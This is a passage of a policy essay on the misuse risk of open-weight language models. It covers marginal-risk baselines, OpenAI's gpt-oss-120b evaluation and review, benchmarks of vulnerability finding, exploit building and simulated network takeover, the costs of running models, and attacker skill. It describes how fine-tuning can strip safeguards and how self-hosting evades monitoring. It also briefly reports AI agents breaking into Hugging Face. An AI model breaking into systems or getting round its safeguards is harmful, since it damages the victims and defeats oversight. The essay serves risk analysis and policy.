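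The baseline for marginal risk changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI then cited them as evidence that its model would not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have counted as a larger advance if OpenAI had finished testing a little earlier.

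A single developer can control only its own release. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss-120b private, people could still have used Kimi K2, so marginal risk is the right measure of what OpenAI's decision changed. But a government writing a rule for all developers has to compare a world with all eight releases to a world with none, so the relevant figure there is the $32 million or the $500 million.

Wallace's team recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. In the example, a fixed limit of 70 would stop the eighth release. But the limit has to apply to every developer, because once one has published a model that scores 72, another can truthfully say that its own model, at 74, adds only 2 points.

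### A closed model is a different baseline

OpenAI also argued that the retrained gpt-oss-120b was on the whole no more capable than o3. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. But the company that runs a closed model can catch some attackers who try this, while nobody monitors how people use a model they have downloaded.

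Oversight can matter more than capability. Suppose ten attackers try to use a closed model and the company stops nine of them. An open model half as useful would help all ten, so it would contribute five times as much to the harm as the closed model.

Closed models are less secure than this comparison may suggest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2024 research in which a small amount of retraining through OpenAI's own service, costing less than $0.20, compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Any company that lets customers retrain its models has a version of this weakness. Kapoor's team also warns against assuming that a closed release is safe.

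But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and a company can screen requests to retrain its closed model, which the publisher of an open model can't do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open models. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, an added risk that comparing test scores would not detect.

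On balance the objection weakens OpenAI's comparison with o3 as evidence about marginal risk. It doesn't affect the comparison with Kimi K2 and the other open models, which anyone can use without oversight.

### OpenAI judged its own model

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss-120b, and it also chose the tests, the comparison models and the threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then decided that the model had not reached the High threshold.

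OpenAI showed a draft and non-public details to three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who together made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Some of these changes made the tests stricter, such as adding a set of questions whose answers weren't already online. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* was also presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the weights are public, outsiders who can afford it can repeat the experiment.

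For the review, OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that its conclusions stayed the same, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the final one. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table shows 8.

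METR's main remaining complaint concerns the threshold for classifying a model as High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close gpt-oss-120b came to the threshold, though they can compare its scores with those of other models. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that developers show any updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

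## Cyberattacks with small and large open models

Cyberattacks are a good test of the size argument because the whole attack takes place on computers. Researchers can build a simulated company network, tell a model to break in and measure how far it gets. In tests from 2026, models small enough for one GPU spotted some serious software flaws when given the relevant code. The open models known to have got furthest into simulated networks have at least 750 billion parameters, and even they were months behind the best closed models.

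### Five kinds of work

An attack that relies on a newly discovered software flaw can involve five kinds of work:

- searching a large body of code for the parts worth examining
- spotting a flaw in one of those parts
- rejecting false alarms, where code looks dangerous but isn't
- building an exploit, which turns the flaw into access or control
- carrying an intrusion through a network, often in dozens of steps

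In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, divides most of this work in a similar way. He argues that small models are good enough for much of it and that the surrounding software and expertise matter more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system and can run it with any company's models. However, it published its test transcripts, so others can check the tests.

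### Spotting a flaw in isolated code

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described several old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. Fort took one of them, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and extracted the one function that contained it. He gave eight models this code and some background in a single request, without tools. All eight identified the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and fits on a gaming graphics card.

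A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder because recognizing it takes several steps of mathematical reasoning. AISLE graded the answers itself and found that only one model fully explained the flaw.

Soon after Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw when he gave it the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort then tried the corrected code on seven of the models, testing most of them three times.

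| Model | Total parameters | Grade on the harder flaw | Corrected code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | C | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | F | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | none given | D | 1 of 3 |
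| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | none given | C+ | not tried |

Size predicts these results poorly. The best model in both columns, gpt-oss-120b, runs on one data-centre GPU and did better than two models with six to nine times as many parameters. Qwen3 32B labelled the harder flaw safe but was second best at recognizing the corrected code. There is weak evidence that size helps with the harder flaw, since the three open models above 100 billion parameters all got at least a B−, while the three smaller ones ranged from B+ to F.

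Results on the harder flaw also varied among strong closed models. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the company Vidoc Security tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with two such models. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

### Why false alarms matter

In 13 of the 19 runs on corrected code, the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. A model that flags all code as dangerous would also score perfectly on the original code, so Fort's eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks.

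False alarms do the most damage in a large search, because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 35,000 files and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. A scanner finds 15 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound files, which is about 350. The share of its reports that are real is

15 ÷ (15 + 350) = 4%.

If the scanner wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the sound files, the share would rise to 30%. A defender who wants to fix everything has to check every report. An attacker who can recognize a real flaw can stop at the first one, after about 23 checks on average in the first case and 3 in the second.

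Fort also gave more than 25 models a short program that looks dangerous but is harmless. Several small or cheap models, including gpt-oss-20b, got it right, while many expensive closed ones got it wrong. He describes this as close to the reverse of what one would expect from the models' sizes. But this is a single exercise, and gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B failed it too. Fort first ran it in May 2025, before the release of Opus 4.6, which passes.

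Stronger models have a clear advantage in confirming software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on Mythos Preview and finds that people who used the model to check their own software reported few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves the flaw is real. A small model that can't build one has to judge the code by reading it, or leave that to a person.

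### Searching a whole program

Critics of AISLE's test replied that finding where to look is most of the task. Fort had given the models one function from millions of lines of code, often with a hint about what to consider. He accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the same models would do unaided. But he argues that a good harness, the software around the model, can narrow the search. He says Anthropic's harness did this for Mythos by having a model rank the files and starting with the most suspicious.

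Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested the critics' point. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a set of tools and the files containing the two flaws, and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to examine. Vidoc got Opus 4.6 to find the OpenBSD flaw every time, so the instructions and tools evidently make a large difference even with the same model.

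Fort answered the critics with a scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that examines every file in a program. For each file, the model first writes a briefing on what the code does. It then looks for flaws, and this is followed by several rounds meant to reject false alarms. The model can search the rest of the program for related text, but it can't run any code.

AISLE first tried the scanner on the complete 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. On the corrected file, only Qwen3 32B still reported the flaw, and it did so once.

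The extra rounds seem to have helped gpt-oss-20b, which had failed all three of its earlier runs on corrected code and now passed all three. It also missed the real flaw once, which it hadn't done before. But Fort counted a run on the corrected file as a success if the model didn't report that particular flaw, even if it raised false alarms about other parts of the file.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of its reports passed the automatic checks. AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one previously unfixed bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that had apparently been there for 26 years.

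So a cheap model can find real flaws without anyone pointing to them. This is less direct evidence about one-GPU models, because the full scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model whose size OpenAI hasn't published. AISLE tried the open models only on files it already knew contained a flaw. They did well on the 26-year-old bug, which gpt-oss-20b found in all three runs, but a model that finds a flaw half the time would also find it in all three runs one time in eight.

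AISLE also tried the scanner on 15 flaws it had already discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner reliably found only a handful, and some of the others were not found by any model. Fort expects this method to miss many complex flaws.

A small model with a good harness can therefore do much of the searching and spotting when the flaw is of a familiar kind. The consultancy Booz Allen likewise argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models alone understates the risk, and people should assess the model, harness and tools together. That view supports the resources argument only while good harnesses are scarce, and AISLE has published its scanner for anyone to use.

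### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

Fort asked the open models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Most gave plausible plans, but nobody built or ran the exploits they described. Mythos's exploit overcame a practical obstacle in an inventive way, and none of the other models found the same solution. Some suggested alternatives, but Fort didn't test those either. He concedes that the strongest models may matter more for building exploits than for finding flaws.

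Epoch AI reached a similar view by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from Mythos Preview. At 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw.

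*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, provides the most direct comparison between open and closed models on exploits. It uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is told what the flaw is and has to exploit it. It gets partial credit for intermediate stages, and the top stage is running code of its choice on the target.

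Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 didn't reach the top stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 (49%). Because there were only 41 tries, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, but that is still far below the strongest models' rate. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the exploits.

Partial credit can hide the difference that matters most to a victim, which is whether an attacker can take control of a program or only crash it. Someone with a partial exploit may only be able to crash the program unless he has the skill to complete the exploit.

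### A 32-step intrusion

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens per run.

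AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover in April 2026. The next month, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table combines these with the later results for open models. The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's account of AISI's first test of that model.

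| Model | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | closed | none given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | open, 753 billion | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | open, 2.8 trillion | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them took over the network in 7 runs out of 10.

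Small differences in reliability at each step add up over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model would need to pass each step 93% of the time to succeed in 1 run out of 10, and 99% of the time to succeed in 7 out of 10. Under those assumptions, Kimi K3 would be about 6 percentage points less reliable per step than the leaders.

If a model had the same 93% chance of completing every step, it would average 12 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17, so some steps must be much harder than others. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack a specific hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

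"The Last Ones" is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers built in a route to full control. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gives it access and tells it to, but does not conclude that it could beat a good security team.

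### How far open models were behind in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models more systematically. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered most likely to be the leading open models at the time. For each, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

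Besides "The Last Ones", AISI used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. Someone with a technical background could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Open model | Parameters | Match on short tasks | Match on "The Last Ones" |
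|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. That time may be shorter than developers expect. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with cyber skills like Mythos's. GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos on many tests, arrived within weeks.

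The 4-to-7-month figure has several limits. AISI regards the long simulation as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also didn't tune its set-up to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The estimate compares open models with closed models released no later than February 2026. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

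These results give mixed support to the idea that cyber ability grows with size. Kimi K3, the largest of the three models, got the furthest into the network, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on both tests despite having more than twice as many parameters. Comparing open models with closed ones can't show whether size matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models. The closed models could be ahead because of their training rather than their size.

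None of these three open models is a one-GPU model in the usual sense. Even GLM-5.2, the smallest, would take up about 377 GB at 4 bits per parameter and need five 80 GB data-centre GPUs.

### Later open models

Kimi K3 was available only through Moonshot AI's own service when the two institutes tested it. The company later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. This fits AISI's estimate of the lag. Kimi K3 also completed no exploits in ExploitBench, which fits the estimate too, since Mythos Preview was only about three months old at the time.

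GLM-5.3 is the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI uses that model's score to estimate how far open models lag on cyber, and Alexander Barry reports the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The gap was smaller in a November 2026 test in which the evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarizes WIRED's report on the results, a DeepSeek model with downloadable weights met 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. On the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

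In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. To limit its hacking ability, the company said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice problems while keeping general programming. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

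Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, with no reported change in model size. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. General programming skill probably carries over to hacking, so a developer can't remove a model's hacking ability without losing some of its programming skill.

The strongest closed models now succeed against harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that was better defended and had no attack route planted in it. Both models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

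Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching the network and one standard Windows defence was off. A set-up mistake also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The result is still a large advance on "The Last Ones", because the models had to find and develop the attack themselves.

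No open model has a published result on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind, one would match it around March or April 2027. That model would probably need many GPUs.

### What this implies for a gaming card

The published results for "The Last Ones" don't include any model that fits on a gaming card, so there is only indirect evidence of how such a model would perform. In 2025, the retrained gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for a gaming card, couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. Gaming-card models have improved a great deal since then, but their scores on general tests don't show how well they would carry out a long intrusion.

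On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a strong model that runs on a gaming card was about 11 months behind the frontier. If the same lag applied to cyberattacks, such a model would have matched Opus 4.5 around October 2026 and would match the first version of Mythos Preview around March 2027. In "The Last Ones", the model would go from stalling at about step 11 to occasionally taking over the whole network. Adding four months to account for open models' weaker results on private tests would move the Mythos Preview date to July 2027.

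In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model eleven months behind is 2.3 doublings behind, so it would complete tasks only about a fifth as long. Many tasks of that length would still be useful to an attacker, especially one who can plan the intrusion himself and give the model one piece at a time.

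An attacker can use different models for different steps. He could search code for vulnerabilities with a small model at home, where nobody monitors it, then rent time on a larger open model to build the exploit. If the exploit becomes public, other attackers can use it without any model until the owners of the affected machines install a fix.

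## The attacker's money and hardware

An attacker who wants a language model's help may have to pay to train a model, adapt it to his purpose, and run it. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody who downloads them has to pay for training, which is by far the largest of these costs. The financial part of the resources argument then rests mostly on the cost of running the model, which is high for someone who wants to run a very large model privately. But an attacker can also buy the same model's output from a hosting company, often for less than $50 per attempted attack.

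### Training, adapting and running

Training a large language model can cost more than $100 million, which most cybercrime groups couldn't come close to affording, according to *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI* (Buntz, 2024). A report cited by NTIA found that the training cost of leading models doubles about every ten months. An attacker with enough money may still be unable to get the chips. In leaked comments quoted in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the head of DeepSeek told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000.

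Smaller models cost much less to train. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $9 million at $4.17 per GPU-hour. Training gpt-oss-20b would cost roughly a tenth as much. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to both figures. An attacker who downloads a small model therefore saves less money than one who downloads a large model, though neither could easily have built their own.

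Adapting a released model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one, and NTIA expects the gap to widen. For example, retraining Gemma 4 31B on 300 million tokens takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual formula. An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in 38 hours. Finding suitable text and working out how to train on it could cost much more than the computing, which is why OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b assumed an attacker with millions of dollars.

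| Cost | Example | Rough amount | Who pays after a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | gpt-oss-120b | $9 million | the developer |
| Adapting | Gemma 4 31B, 300 million tokens | $160 | whoever does it first |
| Running | Gemma 4 31B on a gaming card for a day | $2 | every user |

The first two amounts cover only GPU time at $4.17 an hour. The third is for electricity, assuming the card draws 450 watts and a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents.

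### Hinton's nuclear comparison

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, believes that publishing the weights of large models lowers the barrier to misuse too far. Discussing cyberattacks and engineered viruses in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that misuse "gets much easier if you release the weights of a large model", because others can then fine-tune it. In *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, Balakrishnan and McIntyre report his blunter claim that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops.

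The comparison to nuclear weapons makes most sense if the weights correspond to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Producing this material takes a large industrial effort, which keeps most groups from building a bomb. Nuclear explosions and large language models both depend on finite physical inputs (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Training a model is then like enriching uranium, and someone who downloads the weights skips that step.

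The comparison to plutonium is too mild in one respect because, unlike plutonium, weights can be copied by anyone without limit. But it also leaves out a barrier, since someone with the weights of a very large model still needs a great many chips to run it.

Hinton's warnings are about large models, so they support the claim in the size argument that releasing a large model may add a lot of misuse risk. They don't show that releasing a model is dangerous when an equally good one is already available.

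### Lambert's $10,000 a day

Lambert argues against such fears by pointing out that running a model like Claude Mythos would cost far more than downloading it. In Interconnects, he starts from estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has 3 to 5 trillion parameters. Mythos's preview price was five times that of Opus, and he guesses that the model is about twice as large and much less efficient to run. He settles on a figure of 8 trillion parameters, and thinks a model that size would need on the order of 100 H100 GPUs, costing about $10,000 a day, and might still be very slow. He warns readers not to treat these figures as fact.

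His total implies a rental price of $4.17 per GPU-hour. Prices vary with the provider and contract length, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. At $2 an hour, 100 GPUs would cost $4,800 a day, and at $8 they would cost $19,200.

The number of GPUs is also plausible. At 8 bits per parameter, 8 trillion parameters take up 8,000 GB, which exactly fills 100 cards with 80 GB each. At 4 bits, they would fill 50 of these cards, and working memory would require some more. Ten of AMD's 432 GB cards could also hold the 4-bit weights.

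The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that an open model would have to be as large as Mythos to match it. GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks. If Lambert is right about the size of Opus, GLM-5.2 has about a seventh to a quarter as many parameters. At the same ratio, an open model could match Mythos with 1.2 to 2 trillion parameters and fit on 8 to 13 GPUs at 4 bits, which would cost $800 to $1,300 a day. It may need more parameters to match Mythos on long attacks, where GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6.

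The next table applies Lambert's implied price of $100 per GPU per day to several open models. It gives the smallest number of 80 GB GPUs that can hold each model's weights at about 4 bits per weight. Real systems need extra memory, and cloud companies usually rent these GPUs in machines of eight, so actual bills would be higher.

| Model | Total parameters | Minimum GPUs | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
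| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 1 | $100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 5 | $500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.7 trillion | 11 | $1,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 19 | $1,900 |
| Lambert's guess for Mythos | 8 trillion | 50 | $5,000 |

The cost of running a model privately grows with its size, as Lambert argues, but it also falls over time. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance drops five- to tenfold a year. If private running costs fell as fast, $10,000 a day would become $1,000 to $2,000 after one year and $100 to $400 after two.

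### What an attack costs at a host's prices

An attacker doesn't have to run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because many companies host such models and charge by the token, as closed developers do. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to calculate the cost of one attempt at its 32-step simulated intrusion.

| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Average per million tokens |
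|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | closed | about $85 | 85 cents |
| GLM-5.2 | open | about $46 | 46 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $1.19 | 1.2 cents |

The figures for the open models are approximate because AISI bought tokens for them from other companies. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

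At these prices, Lambert's barrier mostly disappears for anyone willing to use a host. Renting the five GPUs that GLM-5.2 needs would cost $500 a day, so an attacker would have to complete 11 runs a day before renting became cheaper than buying tokens. The threshold for DeepSeek V4-Pro would be more than 900 runs a day.

The hosted price doesn't follow model size either. DeepSeek V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2, yet its run costs about a fortieth as much. A host's price depends partly on the number of active parameters and on discounts for text the model has already processed. It may also depend on how much money the host is willing to lose to attract customers.

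An attacker also pays for the runs that fail, so the average cost of a success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. At five times the Opus price, a Mythos run would cost about $425 if it used a similar mix of tokens. The early version of Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in 3 runs out of 10, so each takeover would cost about $1,400 on average, which is still small. Anthropic's choice of customers, much more than the price, keeps most criminals from using Mythos this way.

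The saving from open weights is therefore a minor part of their appeal to an attacker, because someone who can afford $46 for a run can probably afford $85. The larger benefit is avoiding the closed developer's monitoring.

### Why buying tokens is cheaper than renting GPUs

A GPU that serves several people at the same time can read the active weights from memory once and use them for everyone's next token. A host with many customers can therefore split the cost of each read among them.

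An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second from its memory. The weights of Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits take up 15.4 GB, so a single user running it on one H100 could get at most about 217 tokens per second, or 780,000 an hour. At $4.17 an hour for the GPU, a million tokens would cost about $5.30. If the same GPU served 50 users, each at close to that speed, a million tokens would cost about 11 cents. The real saving would be smaller, because each conversation also needs its own memory and computation.

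A mixture-of-experts model needs more simultaneous users than a dense model to get the full benefit of batching, because their tokens often go to different experts. This favours large hosts over a gang with its own cluster. An attacker who rents GPUs also pays for them while they sit idle, whereas a host can use that time to serve other customers.

An attacker can get some of the benefit of sharing hardware by running many attempts at once. This helps if he is scanning thousands of files or writing thousands of emails, but much less if he is breaking into one network, where each step depends on the last.

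### What the attacker gives up

A host sees every request it receives, and it decides which version of the model to run and whether to add filters. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude, a closed model, "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported accounts that had misused its models. A company hosting an open model could do the same with its own customers if it chose to monitor their requests.

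Renting GPUs gives an attacker more privacy. The cloud company knows who is paying and can switch off the machine, but it doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model. The customer can also load weights that he or someone else has modified.

| Way of running the model | Cost | Who normally sees the requests | Modified weights | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card at home | about $2 a day, plus the card | only the user | yes | police who find the user |
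| Rented GPUs | about $100 per GPU per day | only the user | yes | the cloud company |
| Tokens from a host | about $1 to $46 per long run | the user and the host | usually no | the host |

An attacker who uses a hosted model gives up control of the weights, but that may not matter much for cyberattacks. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but not often enough to prevent the testing. The attacker would therefore mainly be giving up privacy. Control of the weights could matter more in biology, where the released gpt-oss-120b refused nearly all of OpenAI's questions about creating threats.

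### Hosts as a point of enforcement

Because large models need a host, governments have some power over them even after the weights are public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the United States could ban open models that fail a safety assessment. He says attackers would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where fewer people would use them.

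MacCarthy's argument is fairly convincing for a model that needs 19 data-centre GPUs, but much weaker for one that fits on a gaming GPU. Once a user has the file, the smaller model runs without an internet connection, so there is no company to send an order to and no traffic to watch.

Even for large models, a ban's effectiveness would depend on who owns the computers. MacCarthy acknowledges that American law can't easily reach offshore facilities and proposes cooperation with China and other countries. Until that cooperation exists, an attacker could move to a foreign host that doesn't vet its customers. Criminals have also long hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and they could steal GPU time in much the same way.

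The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in 2026, would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill applies only above fairly high dollar thresholds and sets a maximum fine of about $20 million a day. It could help with models that large companies serve, but not with downloaded copies.

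Orders to hosts could also hurt defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because Claude's safeguards had mistaken their work for an attack. If the government had told hosts to stop serving those models, the investigators would have needed their own hardware or special permission to use a closed model.

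### Which attackers money stops

Whether an attacker can afford a model depends on how much he expects to earn with it. Puri's phishing scenario involves about 10,000 emails, or 3 million tokens if each email takes 300. Gemma 4 31B could write them on a gaming card in about 13 hours at the card's theoretical top speed, using little more than $1 of electricity. Puri based the scenario on a real fraud that cost Ubiquiti more than $46 million, enough to pay for Lambert's cluster for over 12 years.

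That was an unusually large fraud, and most criminals have much less to spend. The FBI's $2.9 billion total for business email scams in 2023 measures what victims lost, and criminals keep only part of that. The total also doesn't show how the money is divided among gangs.

A more useful test for a gang is whether the model would earn back its cost. Renting Lambert's cluster for a week would cost $70,000, so the gang would have to expect more than that in extra income. A ransomware group that extorts large companies might accept that cost. A small group that steals a few thousand dollars at a time would probably do better to use a one-GPU model or buy tokens.

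Terrorists don't expect to earn back what they spend, so they are limited by the money they have. But someone who wants advice needs far fewer tokens than someone running an automated attack. A patient person could get about five long answers from Kimi K3 in two weeks on a home computer by reading the weights from disk. That would cost almost nothing and leave no record with a hosting provider.

Governments can afford any of the models in these tables, and some could train their own. Established criminal groups can afford to rent enough GPUs to run today's largest open models, at least for short periods. Cost is an obstacle mainly for individuals and small groups who want to run a very large model privately, at high speed and for a long time. It would stop few attackers from running a model that fits on a gaming card.

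## The attacker's skill

Almost anyone can afford to run a model that fits on a gaming card, so for small models the resources argument depends mainly on skill. Its defenders say that an attacker needs hands-on experience, good judgement about targets and the ability to notice mistakes, none of which can be downloaded with the weights. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices did no better with mid-2025 AI models than with the internet alone. But the trial could easily have missed a real improvement, and some of the novices failed because of bad advice that newer models avoid. In cybercrime, some attackers have already used models to make up for skills they lacked.

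### The case that skill is the barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives one of the fullest statements of this view. She argues that a laboratory protocol leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and often can't explain. Some of this knowledge belongs to a whole team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

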